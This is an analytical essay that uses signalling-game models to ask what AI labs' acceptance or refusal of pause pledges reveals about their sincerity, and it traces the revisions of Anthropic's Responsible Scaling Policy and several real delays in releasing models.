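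Now suppose the pledge appeals to more of the sincere labs, and 40 of them accept along with 2 of the insincere ones. A refusal then lowers the estimated probability that a lab is sincere to 60/158, or 38%, and an acceptance raises it to 40/42, or 95%.

In both cases, the estimates after a refusal and after an acceptance, weighted by how often each answer occurs, average back to 50%. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2025), in *Signaling with Commitment*, use this property of rational updating to analyse what an audience can learn from an organisation's decisions. The property limits how far a refusal can lower the estimate when refusals are common. If only 6 labs in 200 sign, a refusing lab is still 48% likely to be sincere, even if all six signers are. Outsiders therefore learn much more from a lab's acceptance of a very demanding pledge than from its refusal.

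The estimate after an acceptance is also much less secure than the estimate after a refusal. The 95% depends heavily on the assumption that only 2 in 100 insincere labs would accept, and nobody can measure that rate. If 10 accepted, an acceptance would raise the estimate to only 80%, and if 20 did, to 67%. The estimate after a refusal would barely change, rising from 38% to 40% or 43%.

People who disagreed about a lab before it refused will probably still disagree afterwards. With the 40% and 2% acceptance rates, a sceptic who starts at 20% moves to 13%, and a supporter who starts at 80% moves to 71%. Further refusals add very little, because a lab that expects its rivals to race ahead will refuse each time for the same reason. If ten refusals were independent, and each as weak as the one that moved the estimate to 49%, they would together lower it to about 40%.

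### An acceptance nobody expected

The updating rule fails if a lab signs when outsiders were certain that none would. They have no acceptance rates to compare, so the rule lets them believe anything about that lab. The best known way to narrow down these beliefs is the *intuitive criterion*, from *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987). It applies when only one type of lab could gain from signing, even if outsiders reacted as favourably as they reasonably could. Outsiders should then conclude that the lab that signed is of that type.

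*Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes on signalling, describes this as an unspoken speech by the sender. A lab's speech would be roughly, "You should believe that I am sincere, because an insincere lab would have no reason to sign this."

Whether the speech is convincing depends on how much each lab would lose by accepting. Suppose again that everybody expects labs to refuse and outsiders think each lab is 50% likely to be sincere. The sincere lab keeps 2 by refusing and the insincere lab keeps 3.

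If the sincere lab thinks stopping would help so much that C_S is only 1, it could get 4 − 1 = 3 by signing, which is more than 2. The insincere lab, with C_I = 12, would get at most 6 − 12 = −6. Only the sincere lab could gain by signing, so outsiders should believe that a lab that signs is sincere.

But suppose the insincere lab is short of money and behind on new models, so it would lose only 2 by stopping. It could get 6 − 2 = 4 by signing, which is better than the 3 it keeps by refusing. If the sincere lab would lose 10 by stopping, it can't gain by signing, whatever people think. Outsiders should now conclude that a lab that signs is insincere, and trust it less than before.

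When both types could gain from an unexpected move, the intuitive criterion rules out neither. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007), a survey of the field, describes a stricter test from Cho and Kreps called *D1*. Under D1, outsiders attribute the move to the type that would gain under the wider range of reactions. Suppose the pledge requires a much shorter pause, which would reduce the sincere lab's payoff by 1 and the insincere lab's by 2. The sincere lab gains from signing if outsiders' estimate then rises above 75%, since 75% of 4, minus 1, is the 2 it keeps by refusing. The insincere lab needs an estimate above 83%. The sincere lab would gain under a wider range of estimates, so outsiders applying D1 attribute the signature to it.

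But if the short stop cost each lab 1, the insincere lab would need only 67%, and D1 would attribute the signature to it instead. When benefits are proportional to outsiders' estimates, D1 attributes the signature to the type with the lower cost relative to its benefit. An insincere lab that gains more from being believed can therefore pass the test even if stopping costs it as much as it costs a sincere lab.

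It would be rash to go from certainty that a lab is sincere to certainty that it isn't over a one-point difference in estimated cost. Sobel describes a milder rule, *divinity*, which only requires outsiders not to lower the relative odds of the type more likely to gain. With costs of 1 and 2, they could give that type any probability from 50% upwards. Eső and Schummer (2008), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, ask instead whether outsiders could interpret an unexpected action in only one way, because the types that gain from it are exactly the ones they would infer. By that test, signing a pledge for a short pause would be ambiguous, since an insincere lab would also gain if outsiders took its signature as proof of sincerity.

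A deeper difficulty is what Wolitzky calls the "Stiglitz critique". If senders can make such speeches, the speeches and the conclusions people draw from them should be part of the game. Once outsiders let it be known that they would trust any lab that signed up to the short stop, an insincere lab would sign too, and a signature would no longer prove that a lab was sincere. Wolitzky also notes that in Spence's model, the intuitive criterion picks out the separating outcome that requires the least signaling when there are two types of worker, but that the argument fails with three or more. Labs surely fall into more than two types, since they vary by degrees in how much they would give up for safety.

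None of these tests helps with the original costs of 10 and 12, because neither lab could gain from signing, however favourably outsiders reacted. Sobel points out that D1 then places no restriction on what outsiders believe. If a lab signed anyway, they would have to conclude that they had misjudged somebody's costs. Signing would suggest sincerity if the lab had found alarming evidence and expected others to follow, but not if it was about to run out of money. Outsiders would learn more from the lab's accounts and its position in the race than from the pledge itself.

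### Is a refusal like withholding information?

People often treat silence as an admission. If a restaurant won't show its hygiene rating, customers suspect that the rating is bad. A well-known result in economics, which Sobel traces to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, supports this suspicion. In one model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers assume that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

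Suppose an independent tester gives three labs safety scores of 100, 50 and 30. Outsiders know the three scores but not which lab got which. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that each lab has the average score, 60. The lab with 100 does better by publishing. The average of the other two is then 40, so the lab with 50 publishes too. Outsiders can then infer that the remaining lab scored 30. Economists call this *unravelling*, because each disclosure lowers the score that outsiders assume for the labs still silent.

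The same reasoning doesn't apply to pause pledges, where it would have the most sincere lab sign first and the next follow, until only insincere labs were left. A score already exists and outsiders can check it, so a lab with a good score loses nothing by publishing it. A binding pledge commits the lab to stop, which is a loss it would not otherwise bear. When C_S is 10 and B_S is 4, the sincere lab doesn't sign, and the unravelling never begins.

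Even a modest penalty for publishing is enough to keep some labs silent. If publishing a score reduced a lab's payoff by 30, the lab with 100 would still publish, since 70 is more than the 60 outsiders would assume if all three labs stayed silent. The lab with 50 would be left with only 20, so it would stay silent alongside the lab with 30. Outsiders would then assume a score of 40 for any silent lab, which is unfair to the lab with 50. If the penalty were 80, no lab would publish and outsiders would learn nothing from silence.

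The result also requires a message that a dishonest sender cannot send. Sobel gives the example of a pianist who can prove that she plays at least as well as she claims by playing. A sincere lab can't prove in the same way what it would give up in the future, and it may not know for certain itself. Sobel adds that full disclosure depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as better, and a lab's audiences don't agree. Some employees would admire a promise to stop, but it would alarm many investors, so a lab could reasonably say nothing to either group.

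Silence isn't always a bad sign, even when facts are easy to check. *Silence is Safest* (2018), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites research finding that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. It also cites a finding that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings, while slightly lower-rated ones do, to stand out from those below them. An organization with an excellent reputation, such as a lab that people already trust, may have little to gain by proving itself.

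How much outsiders can learn from a lab's response therefore depends on what the lab was asked for. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop or to give him an explanation. Silence about stopping was to be expected from a sincere lab or an insincere one. Silence about an explanation is a little more troubling, because explaining takes little effort. Still, most large companies ignore most protesters, and an explanation would have been hard to verify. Silence would be most suspicious if a lab were asked for a specific document or test result that it was known to have and could safely publish.

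### What a refusal reveals about beliefs

A refusal is also evidence about how a lab expects its rivals to behave. Suppose that half of all labs are sincere and that 40% of each type think stopping would help. Sincere labs sign exactly when they think it would help, while insincere labs sign 2% of the time whatever they think. These assumptions give the same acceptance rates as before, but they also explain why some sincere labs refuse.

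| Kind of lab | Share of all labs | Share of labs that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, thinks stopping would help | 20% | 0% |
| Sincere, thinks stopping would not help | 30% | 38% |
| Insincere, thinks stopping would help | 20% | 25% |
| Insincere, thinks stopping would not help | 30% | 37% |

After a refusal, the chance that the lab is sincere falls from 50% to 38%, and the chance that it thinks stopping would not help rises from 60% to 75%. On these numbers, an outsider learns slightly more about the lab's view of displacement than about its motives. If sincere labs agreed that stopping was useless, an outsider would learn almost nothing about a lab's motives from its refusal.

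A critic could reply that people more readily believe their rivals would race ahead when that belief lets them keep a profitable job. I think that is a fair worry about any lab, and it makes the labs' stated reasons less reliable. But it doesn't make a refusal much more informative, because sincere people have this bias too, and a self-deceived lab would give the same answer as a careful one with the same pessimistic forecast.

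A company may not have a single motive. Rosenstock suggests asking who sent a signal, since it could be the organisation or an individual developer. She also warns against assuming that every signal reflects an intention. On that assumption, questioning what a company's conduct means becomes an accusation of bad faith, even though the company may not have meant to send any particular message.

The way a company makes decisions can matter as much as what its people want. Suppose each of a board's five members independently has a 60% chance of favouring a binding pledge. The company signs 68% of the time if a simple majority can approve the pledge, but only 8% of the time if the vote must be unanimous. An outsider who didn't know the voting rule could easily mistake a cautious procedure for a lack of concern about safety.

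### The critics' best case

Critics who think a refusal discredits a lab must assume that most sincere labs would sign the pledge. The estimates below assume that 2% of insincere labs would sign and that an outsider initially gives the lab a 50% chance of being sincere.

| Sincere labs that accept | Estimate after a refusal | Estimate after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 71% |
| 40% | 38% | 95% |
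| 75% | 20% | 97% |
| 90% | 9% | 98% |

So a refusal should bring the estimate down to 20% only if about three in four sincere labs would sign. A critic can reasonably argue that they would, because a sincere lab that fears extinction should be willing to take a chance on a general slowdown even if the odds are fairly poor. The critic might add that the leading labs are similar enough that one of them stopping would do little harm. On this view, the displacement argument should rarely persuade a sincere lab and is an excuse that an insincere one would use.

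A sincere lab will sign only if it thinks that displacement would add little risk and that others are likely enough to follow, and if it values the expected gain in safety enough to accept its commercial losses. If 90% of sincere labs would meet each of these three conditions, independently of the others, then 73% would sign, and a refusal would lower the estimated probability that a lab is sincere to 22%. If 70% would meet each condition, only 34% would sign, and a refusal would lower the estimate to 40%. Given how uncertain it is that anyone would follow, even 70% seems high for a pledge to stop immediately and indefinitely. The critics' inference is much stronger when the pledge asks for something that a sincere lab could do without giving up much, whatever its rivals did.

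Critics can partly make their reading come true by persuading outsiders to treat every refusal as proof of insincerity. A lab that refuses then loses the benefit of the doubt. A sincere lab with a cost of 3 will now sign, because it gains 4 − 3 = 1 by signing and nothing by refusing. With the numbers above, this changes the decision of sincere labs whose cost is between 2 and 4. A sincere lab with a cost of 10 will still refuse, and outsiders will wrongly conclude that it is insincere.

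## Can a company bind itself to stop?

In the signing game, a lab keeps any pledge it signs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best available test of that assumption. In September 2023 the company promised to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, almost regardless of what its rivals did. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, through its ordinary procedure for revising the policy, and had never paused under it.

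### From "we commit" to "we cannot commit"

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. More capable models required stricter safeguards. The company's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe.

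Under the procedure, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous capabilities every three months and each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold. It aimed to have the tests trigger early, with a sixfold margin between the warning and the real danger. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. It could resume if it confirmed that the test had been too cautious. Otherwise it first had to define the next safety level and put that level's security measures in place. If a model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior executives would consider deleting them.

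Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Its partners would keep their access to existing models during a pause, so some income would continue. The financial promise is the part of the policy that most resembles a costly signal, because a company that sets money aside for a pause gives up other uses of it before any danger appears. But Anthropic named no sum, so outsiders had no obvious way to check the commitment.

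In the 2023 version, Anthropic could envisage loosening its restrictions because of competition only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. An ordinary competitor racing ahead would not have qualified. In a footnote, the company added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

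Anthropic widened that exit in the second version, of October 2024, as GovAI points out. If another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. Anthropic explained in version 2.2 that its own models would then add little to the risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in arguing for US regulation. This nearly reversed the 2023 footnote, sixteen months before the change that made the news.

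| Version | Wording on stopping | What happens if rivals race ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions, but only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic describes "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones |
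| 2.2, May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | As in version 2.0 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the strictest safeguards | Anthropic promises the strictest safeguards only if rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead |

The wording of the clause about competitors mattered less than it seemed to, because Anthropic could also change the policy itself. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could propose any change, and the board could approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody had to show that a rival had done anything. Anthropic used this procedure in February 2026 and did not invoke the clause about competitors.

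In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic turned many of the safeguards it had required of itself into recommendations for the whole industry. It still promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever others did. For much of the rest, it published a roadmap of what it called "not hard commitments but rather public goals". According to GovAI, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not keep up, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do.

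Anthropic revised the policy again on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026, mostly to clarify definitions and give the Trust a larger role in outside reviews. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic repeats word for word its statement that it cannot commit unilaterally.

### Was it ever a commitment?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says that he always expected the policy to change fundamentally, as any new kind of risk management would, and that he never relied on companies pausing voluntarily. He hoped that policies like this one would build agreement that developers should stop under certain conditions, and that governments would then turn that agreement into law. His earlier writing had suggested escape clauses that would apply if a less careful rival was close to building more capable models.

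One critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. He says they contrasted it with vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward, and told him to hold the company to it. Another critic says that people made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in this, but has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. An employee who had publicly defended the policy for stating clearly when Anthropic would pause now says he meant that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change.

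The two sides are partly answering different questions. The first is whether the promise depended on what rivals did, and the critics are mostly right that the 2023 version did not. GovAI argues that the escape clause made all of the old commitments conditional in principle, but in a footnote it describes the original clause as much narrower than the later one. The second question is whether Anthropic could revise the promise. Karnofsky is right that it could, because the company wrote from the start that it would update the policy. But Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". It probably meant that the requirements would restrict what it could do, but a job applicant could easily have thought it meant that Anthropic could never change them.

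GovAI thinks that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. It still thinks that dropping the promise was better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have honored the promise and paused, at the risk of being displaced, or it could have left the promise in place and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate its own contribution to the risk. GovAI would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it won't honor. It was also less worried by the loss of the promise because it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

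The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher on Anthropic. He thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, which made future agreements harder, both between labs and with governments. He notes that many people had understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI, and that the company did so and then said it had never promised not to. He gives it credit for announcing the change openly instead of slipping it in just before a release, and he doesn't think it should pause merely because it once said it would. But he wants Anthropic to say that it "intends" to do things, since it has shown that its commitments can change. He has more hope for a lab that takes a stand today that hurts its own interests than for one that promises to take a stand later.

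### What a weak pledge attracts

Let q be the *binding chance*, the probability that somebody or something holds a lab to its pledge when the time comes. In the signing game, being believed was worth 4 to a sincere lab and 6 to an insincere one, and stopping would cost the insincere lab 12. That lab stops only if it has to, so it expects a signature to cost it 12q. It gains by signing, or at least breaks even, if

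12q ≤ 6,

which is true whenever q is 0.5 or less.

A sincere lab that means to keep its word, by contrast, will stop even if nobody can make it, so it bears the full loss whatever q is. That loss was 10 if the lab feared displacement and 3 if it expected stopping to reduce the risk a lot.

| | Weak pledge (q = 0.2, so signing costs the insincere lab 2.4) | Strong pledge (q = 0.8, so signing costs the insincere lab 9.6) |
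|---|---|---|
| **Sincere lab fears displacement (C_S = 10)** | Only the insincere lab wants to sign | Neither wants to sign |
| **Sincere lab expects stopping to help (C_S = 3)** | Both want to sign | Only the sincere lab wants to sign |

Weakening a pledge therefore makes it easier to sign only for labs that don't intend to keep it. This is a problem for critics who would accept a weaker pledge in the hope that more labs will sign. More labs probably would, but the additional signatures would come from the labs those critics most wanted to detect.

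The table assumes that outsiders take a signature as proof of sincerity. If they know that the pledge is weak, they will discount it, and sincere signers will suffer most. If both labs always sign, a signature is worth half as much to the sincere lab, or 2. The lab loses 3 by stopping, so it would do better to refuse. With q at 0.4, an insincere lab could sign a quarter of the time, a signature would raise outsiders' estimate that the signer is sincere to 80%, and the sincere lab would still gain slightly by signing. Once q falls below 0.375, no such balance exists and the sincere lab refuses to sign.

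Nobody can know q for Anthropic's promise, but three things had to happen for it to hold. Anthropic had to recognise that a model had crossed a threshold, the promise had to still be in force then, and someone had to make the company comply. Even if each of these was more likely than not, with chances of 70%, 60% and 80%, q would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.34, which is low enough that an insincere lab would willingly sign.

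The promise failed at the second step, but the first step was also doubtful. GovAI reports the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since a declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The company said that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway, as it had promised.

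A lab can also change the standard it has to meet. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in May 2025, the month the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The new version excluded more insiders, such as employees with regular access to the systems that run the models, from the threats the security standard had to cover. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may well have been. But an outsider checking whether the company had met its standard would have had to notice the change.

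The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. When it announced version 3.0, the company said the old policy had led it to develop better filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own at reasonable cost. In 2024 it also disclosed several small lapses, including a set of tests that finished three days late. So the company took the policy seriously in its everyday work. But an outsider can infer only a little from this about whether it would have paused, because an insincere lab would also keep promises that didn't seriously harm its business.

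### The price of going back on it

Even a lab that escapes its pledge may lose trust. If that loss is R, an insincere lab expects to lose 12q + R(1 − q) by signing. It signs only when q is at most a third if R is 3, or at most a quarter if R is 4. A lab that values its reputation can therefore make a believable promise with less outside enforcement.

Mowshowitz argues that anger at broken promises was what enforced the policy. Karnofsky sees the anger partly as evidence that people had mistaken a revisable policy for hard commitments, which counts in favour of making fewer of them. Both can be right, because a promise like this would bind nobody if people didn't get angry when it was broken, but a company has good reason not to promise anything if people get angry at every revision.

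Praising Anthropic for withdrawing early raises a similar difficulty. GovAI and Mowshowitz prefer an open withdrawal in advance to a silent breach, and as a matter of honesty they are surely right. But when outsiders forgive early withdrawals, they also make R smaller. An insincere lab could then sign, enjoy the goodwill for two years, and openly withdraw just before the promise became hard to keep. A sincere lab that had changed its mind about displacement would do the same, so outsiders learn no more from the withdrawal than they would have from a refusal.

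### An honest reason to want a way out

A sincere lab often can't know in advance whether stopping will help. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that others will follow when the danger appears and a 40% chance that they will race ahead. It loses 3 by stopping if they follow and 10 if they race ahead. If the pledge requires it to stop either way, its expected loss is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8, which is more than the 4 it gains from being believed, so it refuses to sign. If a clause releases it whenever rivals race ahead, its expected loss is only 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so it signs.

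The effect on the insincere lab depends on who applies the clause. If the lab decides for itself, it will always find that its rivals are racing ahead, so it loses nothing by signing. If an independent judge decides, and releases the lab only in the 40% of cases where the claim is true, the lab expects to lose 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 by signing, which is more than the 6 it gains. A clause that makes a pledge acceptable to sincere labs can therefore leave the pledge either useless or informative to outsiders. Under version 2.2, Anthropic applied the clause itself.

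### Power shifts and type shifts

Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to believable promises between states, and both need some adjustment for companies.

They call one of these obstacles the power shift problem. A promise made today has to hold in a future where the promiser is much stronger and has more to gain by breaking it. A penalty that looks severe now may look trivial then, particularly if AI has made everyone much richer. A lab could face the same problem. Suppose breaking a pledge costs an insincere lab 15 and stopping costs it 12, so it would rather stop. A few years later its models earn far more, and stopping would cost it 40. It would now accept the penalty of 15 and continue. If the benefit of being believed had also grown from 6 to 20, the penalty would no longer deter it from signing.

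The problem is less severe for a company in some respects. Patell and Guest worry about a state so powerful that no other state could punish it, whereas a company still has to obey its own country's courts. They also doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. A lab makes its safety promises to its own staff, customers and neighbours, who have more reason to object if it breaks them. But a government that values a lab's models may not want to enforce a promise to stop. Anthropic said in February 2026 that policymakers were now prioritising competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level.

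The other obstacle is that a sincere lab may not stay sincere, which is called the type shift problem. If outsiders are certain that a lab is sincere now, but each year there is a 10% chance that new leaders or investors make it insincere, they should put the chance that it is still sincere at about 77% after two and a half years and 59% after five. A pledge that relies on the lab's goodwill therefore becomes less reliable over time.

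Anthropic's history fits this only loosely. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the promise, was not at the company when it made the promise. But Dario Amodei ran the company throughout, and Anthropic attributed the change to slow governments, ambiguous tests and requirements that no company could meet alone. A lab with unchanged values can still drop a promise because its circumstances have changed. Outsiders have to guess whether the values or the circumstances changed. Patell and Guest point out that a person's aims may shift as power comes within reach, which makes the guess harder.

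They suggest that continual diplomacy can help when aims change, because it renews the reassurance. A lab could likewise renew its pledge every year to give outsiders evidence about its current leaders, but this would help only if each renewal required the lab to give something up. A sincere lab also has a motive for binding itself that an insincere lab lacks, because its founders may fear what their successors would do. For such a lab, a high q is one reason to make the pledge.

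### What could hold a company to its word?

The simplest change would be to make the pledge harder to revise, for example by writing it into the company's charter, which directors normally cannot amend without a shareholder vote. That would make a reversal slower and more public, but it might not prevent one, because shareholders are usually the people who would lose most from a pause. The charter would bind the company more tightly if it gave a veto over changes to the pledge to someone who does not profit from continuing.

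Anthropic already had a body that might have played this role. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had a right to be consulted about changes to the policy, but the policy did not require its consent. Suppose a lab's managers have a 20% chance of keeping a pause pledge without any pressure, and trustees would veto a reversal 60% of the time. Then q rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, enough to deter the insincere lab in the signing game. If the trustees would object only 30% of the time, q is 0.44 and the insincere lab still signs. A formal veto therefore does little to make a pledge credible unless outsiders have reason to think the trustees would use it. They would want to know who appoints the trustees, who can remove them, and whether the company can change the trust's rules.

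A contract could also create a penalty. In 2023, Anthropic used contracts to require its distribution partners to agree to safety measures the same as or similar to its own. A contract binding Anthropic itself would give someone a claim against it if it carried on after promising to stop. The difficulty is finding a suitable holder for that claim. An investor or a large customer would gain from the breach and could waive the claim, whereas a safety charity or a public body would have more reason to enforce it. Because of the power shift problem, the penalty would also have to grow with the company, for instance by being set as a share of revenue instead of a fixed sum.

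Patell and Guest's strongest category is the *foreclosure guarantee*, an action that makes breaking the promise difficult or impossible. Anthropic promised something a little like this in version 2.2, which said it would delete a dangerous model's weights if it could not secure the model even with interim measures. Deletion is hard to undo and would lose the company time and money, but the company could still train another model. A closer equivalent would be an arrangement for the lab's supplier of computing power to cut it off until an outside body was satisfied. The supplier would also lose revenue, so it would need its own reason to comply.

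The remaining way to bind a company is by law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. If a law also holds a company to what it has published, someone who doesn't answer to the company's shareholders can enforce the promise, which could raise q a good deal. But a company can meet a duty to publish a framework without promising to pause.

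Anthropic meets these statutory requirements through public documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Neither law stopped it from removing the pause promise from that policy.

The terms for amending a framework matter as much as the penalty for breaching it. If a company can publish a weaker version whenever it likes, an insincere lab will do so and keep building without ever being in breach. Requiring the company to give public reasons for a change would increase the reputational damage, R, but have little effect on q. A long delay before a weaker version took effect would do more, because a lab could not escape its promise as soon as the danger appeared. Requiring a regulator's consent would do more still, but only if the regulator was willing to refuse.

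The most useful law for telling labs apart would enforce a promise to pause without requiring anyone to make one. If every lab had to stop, a lab's compliance would reveal nothing about its motives. If the promise were optional but q were 0.9 for any lab that made it, the insincere lab would lose 10.8 by signing, so it would refuse. A sincere lab that expected stopping to help would still sign, even though it would lose 3. A sincere lab that feared displacement would still refuse, however much enforcement improved.

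## What have the labs' real pauses and delays shown?

A lab that actually stops work has already accepted the losses, so outsiders don't have to guess whether it will keep its word, only why it stopped. Since 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI have held back models and interrupted training, and Anthropic has turned down the US military's terms. An insincere lab would probably have done most of these things to protect itself, but self-protection is a less convincing explanation for refusing the military's terms.

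### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and held it back for most of a year, releasing it in March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The company says in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

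NDTV reported that Dario Amodei later explained the decision on a podcast. He had worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build AI systems safely. He called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it, but he thought it had probably gained the world a few months.

CSET's 2023 brief included a case study of how companies signal their intentions when they release language models, and it used Anthropic's delay as an example of a signal that worked. The brief classed the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up future revenue that it could not recover by keeping its word. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the brief's judgement that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic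 corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur. The brief contrasted this with the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI described the model's risks. Researchers liked the card, but it did less to convince people that OpenAI was committed to safety, because ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and Google had responded by creating a "green lane" to speed up its product reviews.

Helen Toner, one of the brief's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman objected to the brief. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, cites a New York Times report of an email in which Altman said the brief put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the brief as academic work. According to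 a source cited by The Decoder, Altman then tried to have her replaced and misrepresented some board members as supporting her removal. He reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative.

Axios (2023) described the brief as one source of tension between Altman and the board that dismissed him that November, though Toner later said that the press had greatly overplayed it. Altman's reported complaint was about the damage that criticism could do to OpenAI, not about whether CSET had understood Anthropic's delay correctly. Still, the dispute suggests that labs care a good deal about how their restraint compares with a rival's, which is some evidence that being believed is valuable to them.

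A better objection to CSET's reading is that Anthropic may not have expected to lose much by delaying. The strength of a costly signal depends on what the sender expects to lose, and in 2022 few people expected a chatbot to become one of the most popular products in the world. OpenAI itself presented ChatGPT as a low-key research preview. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leading the consumer market was worth 30 units and that Anthropic thought it had a 10% chance of winning that lead by releasing early. Its expected loss from waiting was then only 3 units, however large the loss looks in hindsight. Amodei does say that Anthropic "could see the power of the models", so it may have put the chance higher. But a young company with an unproven product can also have ordinary reasons for waiting, such as wanting to avoid an embarrassing launch.

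Few outsiders seem to have known about the delay while it was happening. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because an insincere lab would rather make its sacrifices in public.

People also dispute whether the delay slowed anyone down. One critic suspected that OpenAI employees had learned what Claude could do, and put about a 30% chance on OpenAI having built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. A defender replied that it was OpenAI that chose to release ChatGPT, and that without that release the wave of excitement would have come later. If the critic is right, the delay achieved less than Amodei thinks, but that hardly changes what the delay shows about his motives, because a sincere lab can make a sacrifice that fails.

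Outsiders can also read too much into a single act. The delay showed what Anthropic would give up in 2022, when it had no chatbot business to lose. But some people who spoke to Amodei came to believe that Anthropic had a policy of never releasing a model ahead of its rivals. Employees later said that this might have been a strategic priority for a time, but was never an explicit commitment.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

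On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic had a large business by then, so holding back a model meant turning away customers. *The Deferral Trap*, a piece on AI governance, reports that internal documents described Mythos as the most capable model Anthropic had developed. The model could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and agencies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before other developers had a similar model.

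Anthropic had two newer models in use by 12 June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June. On 1 July, Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide, with what Anthropic calls stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 was still limited to approved organisations. The public therefore waited a little under three months for a Mythos-era model with safeguards. For part of that time Anthropic was following a government order, so that part of the delay is not evidence of its motives.

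It is hard to estimate how much the restriction cost Anthropic. The company gave up sales of its best model to ordinary customers, but the restriction applied only to release, so Anthropic kept developing and using the model itself. Its partners were also large organisations that any AI company would want as clients.

Critics think Anthropic gained more than it lost. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, summarises the strategy as "Scare, hype, release". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he traces it to 2019, when OpenAI announced that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. Several people who worked on that announcement later went to Anthropic. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* adds that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over the rest of 2019, and that the strategy came from a policy team run by Jack Clark, who later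 co-founded Anthropic. Amodei led the research team that built the model. The venture capitalist David Sacks has suggested another motive for frightening people about AI, which is to bring about regulation that holds back smaller competitors.

Marcus's pattern fits the dates, but a sincere lab would follow much the same pattern. It would warn people about a dangerous model, restrict it while defenders fixed the vulnerabilities, and release a similar model once its safeguards were better. An observer who knows only that the lab eventually released a model can't tell whether it was sincere.

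Sacks's theory fits less well with what happened next. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes how the announcement pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. Within about two months, the administration had shut out Anthropic's own foreign users. Sacks could still be right about the motive, since the plan may have gone wrong.

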